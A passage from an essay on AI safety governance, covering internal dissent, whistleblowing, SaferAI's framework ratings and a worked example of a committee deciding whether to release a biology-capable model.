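But even if the dismissals were justified, they could leave the committee less informed. Korbak knew the incident investigation closely, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Employees will probably say less to outside assessors if they can't tell which conversations might get them fired. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing a list of what staff may tell the embedded assessors, and by letting any researcher take a safety concern directly to Kolter's committee.

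California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to do so. Anonymous reporting works better for misconduct than for a complicated technical doubt, which usually takes several conversations to explain.

### Whose job it is to disagree

Companies rarely state in their safety frameworks who should challenge management. The nonprofit SaferAI rated the published frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), using 65 criteria that included whether a company had designated people to advise and challenge management on decisions involving risk. The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

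The ratings are based on documents, and a company could have a formidable internal critic whom no document mentions. But a critic whose role isn't written down depends on her manager's goodwill. At Thiokol, the head of engineering had the authority to object until a more senior manager asked him to think like a manager.

Telling someone to play devil's advocate may not help much. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found in 2001 that people who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than people assigned to argue a position. A committee should therefore choose a challenger who has real doubts about the decision, and provide enough time and money to investigate them.

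### A committee for one decision

Suppose a company wants to offer a model with advanced biological skills to 5,000 approved laboratories. The committee below has five voting members and three other participants.

| Participant | What they are responsible for | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Risk manager from another industry (chair) | Keeping to the agreed risk limit and combining everyone's estimates | Yes |
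| Independent ML tester | Saying how the tests could have missed something | Yes |
| Laboratory biologist | Saying whether the tests cover the steps that stop attackers | Yes |
| Security specialist | Saying how people could get around the access rules | Yes |
| Public health official | Speaking for people who bear the risk and get no benefit | Yes |
| Lawyer | Setting out legal duties and the company's public promises | No |
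| Challenger with ML expertise, from a different organisation | Trying to disprove the safety case | No |
| Accountable executive | Answering questions, then making the final decision in writing | No |

Two committee members have ML expertise, so that someone besides the independent tester can check her work. Neither works for the company. The company's own testers produce the evidence and send the raw results to the committee and the executive at the same time. The independent tester and the public health official each have one of the five votes on how much risk is acceptable.

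Before anyone sees the test results, the committee sets a limit on the chance that the release causes a disaster: 1 in 10,000 per year. The company's testers then estimate the chance at 1 in 30,000 per year, a third of the limit.

Each participant privately writes down a provisional view and one fact that the others may not know. The chair reads out the facts before anyone gives an opinion. The ML tester writes that the model had only one attempt at each task, and thinks that allowing ten might double the estimate. The security specialist writes that approved customers often share accounts, which might also double it. Either change alone would raise the chance to 1 in 15,000, which is still below the limit, but both together would raise it to 1 in 7,500, which is above it. If each person had a 30% chance of speaking up in an ordinary discussion, the committee would have heard both facts only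 9% of the time.

The committee delays the release for two weeks so that the company can repeat the tests with ten attempts. The challenger chooses some of the new tasks. The extra attempts raise the estimate by a fifth, so the combined chance is now 1 in 12,500. The challenger still objects that the two corrections may not be independent, because people who share accounts can also share successful attempts. Nobody can reliably estimate the size of this effect. The security specialist proposes tying each account to a physical key, which would make sharing much harder, and the ML tester agrees that this resolves most of the objection.

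The committee votes four to one to recommend release with the keys. The public health official votes against because she thinks the limit itself was too generous, and the chair attaches her reasons to the recommendation. The executive may reject the recommendation if she explains why in writing to the board, which also receives the challenger's report. The executive accepts the recommendation and signs. Her approval lasts six months, or until someone finds a way to make the model substantially more capable.
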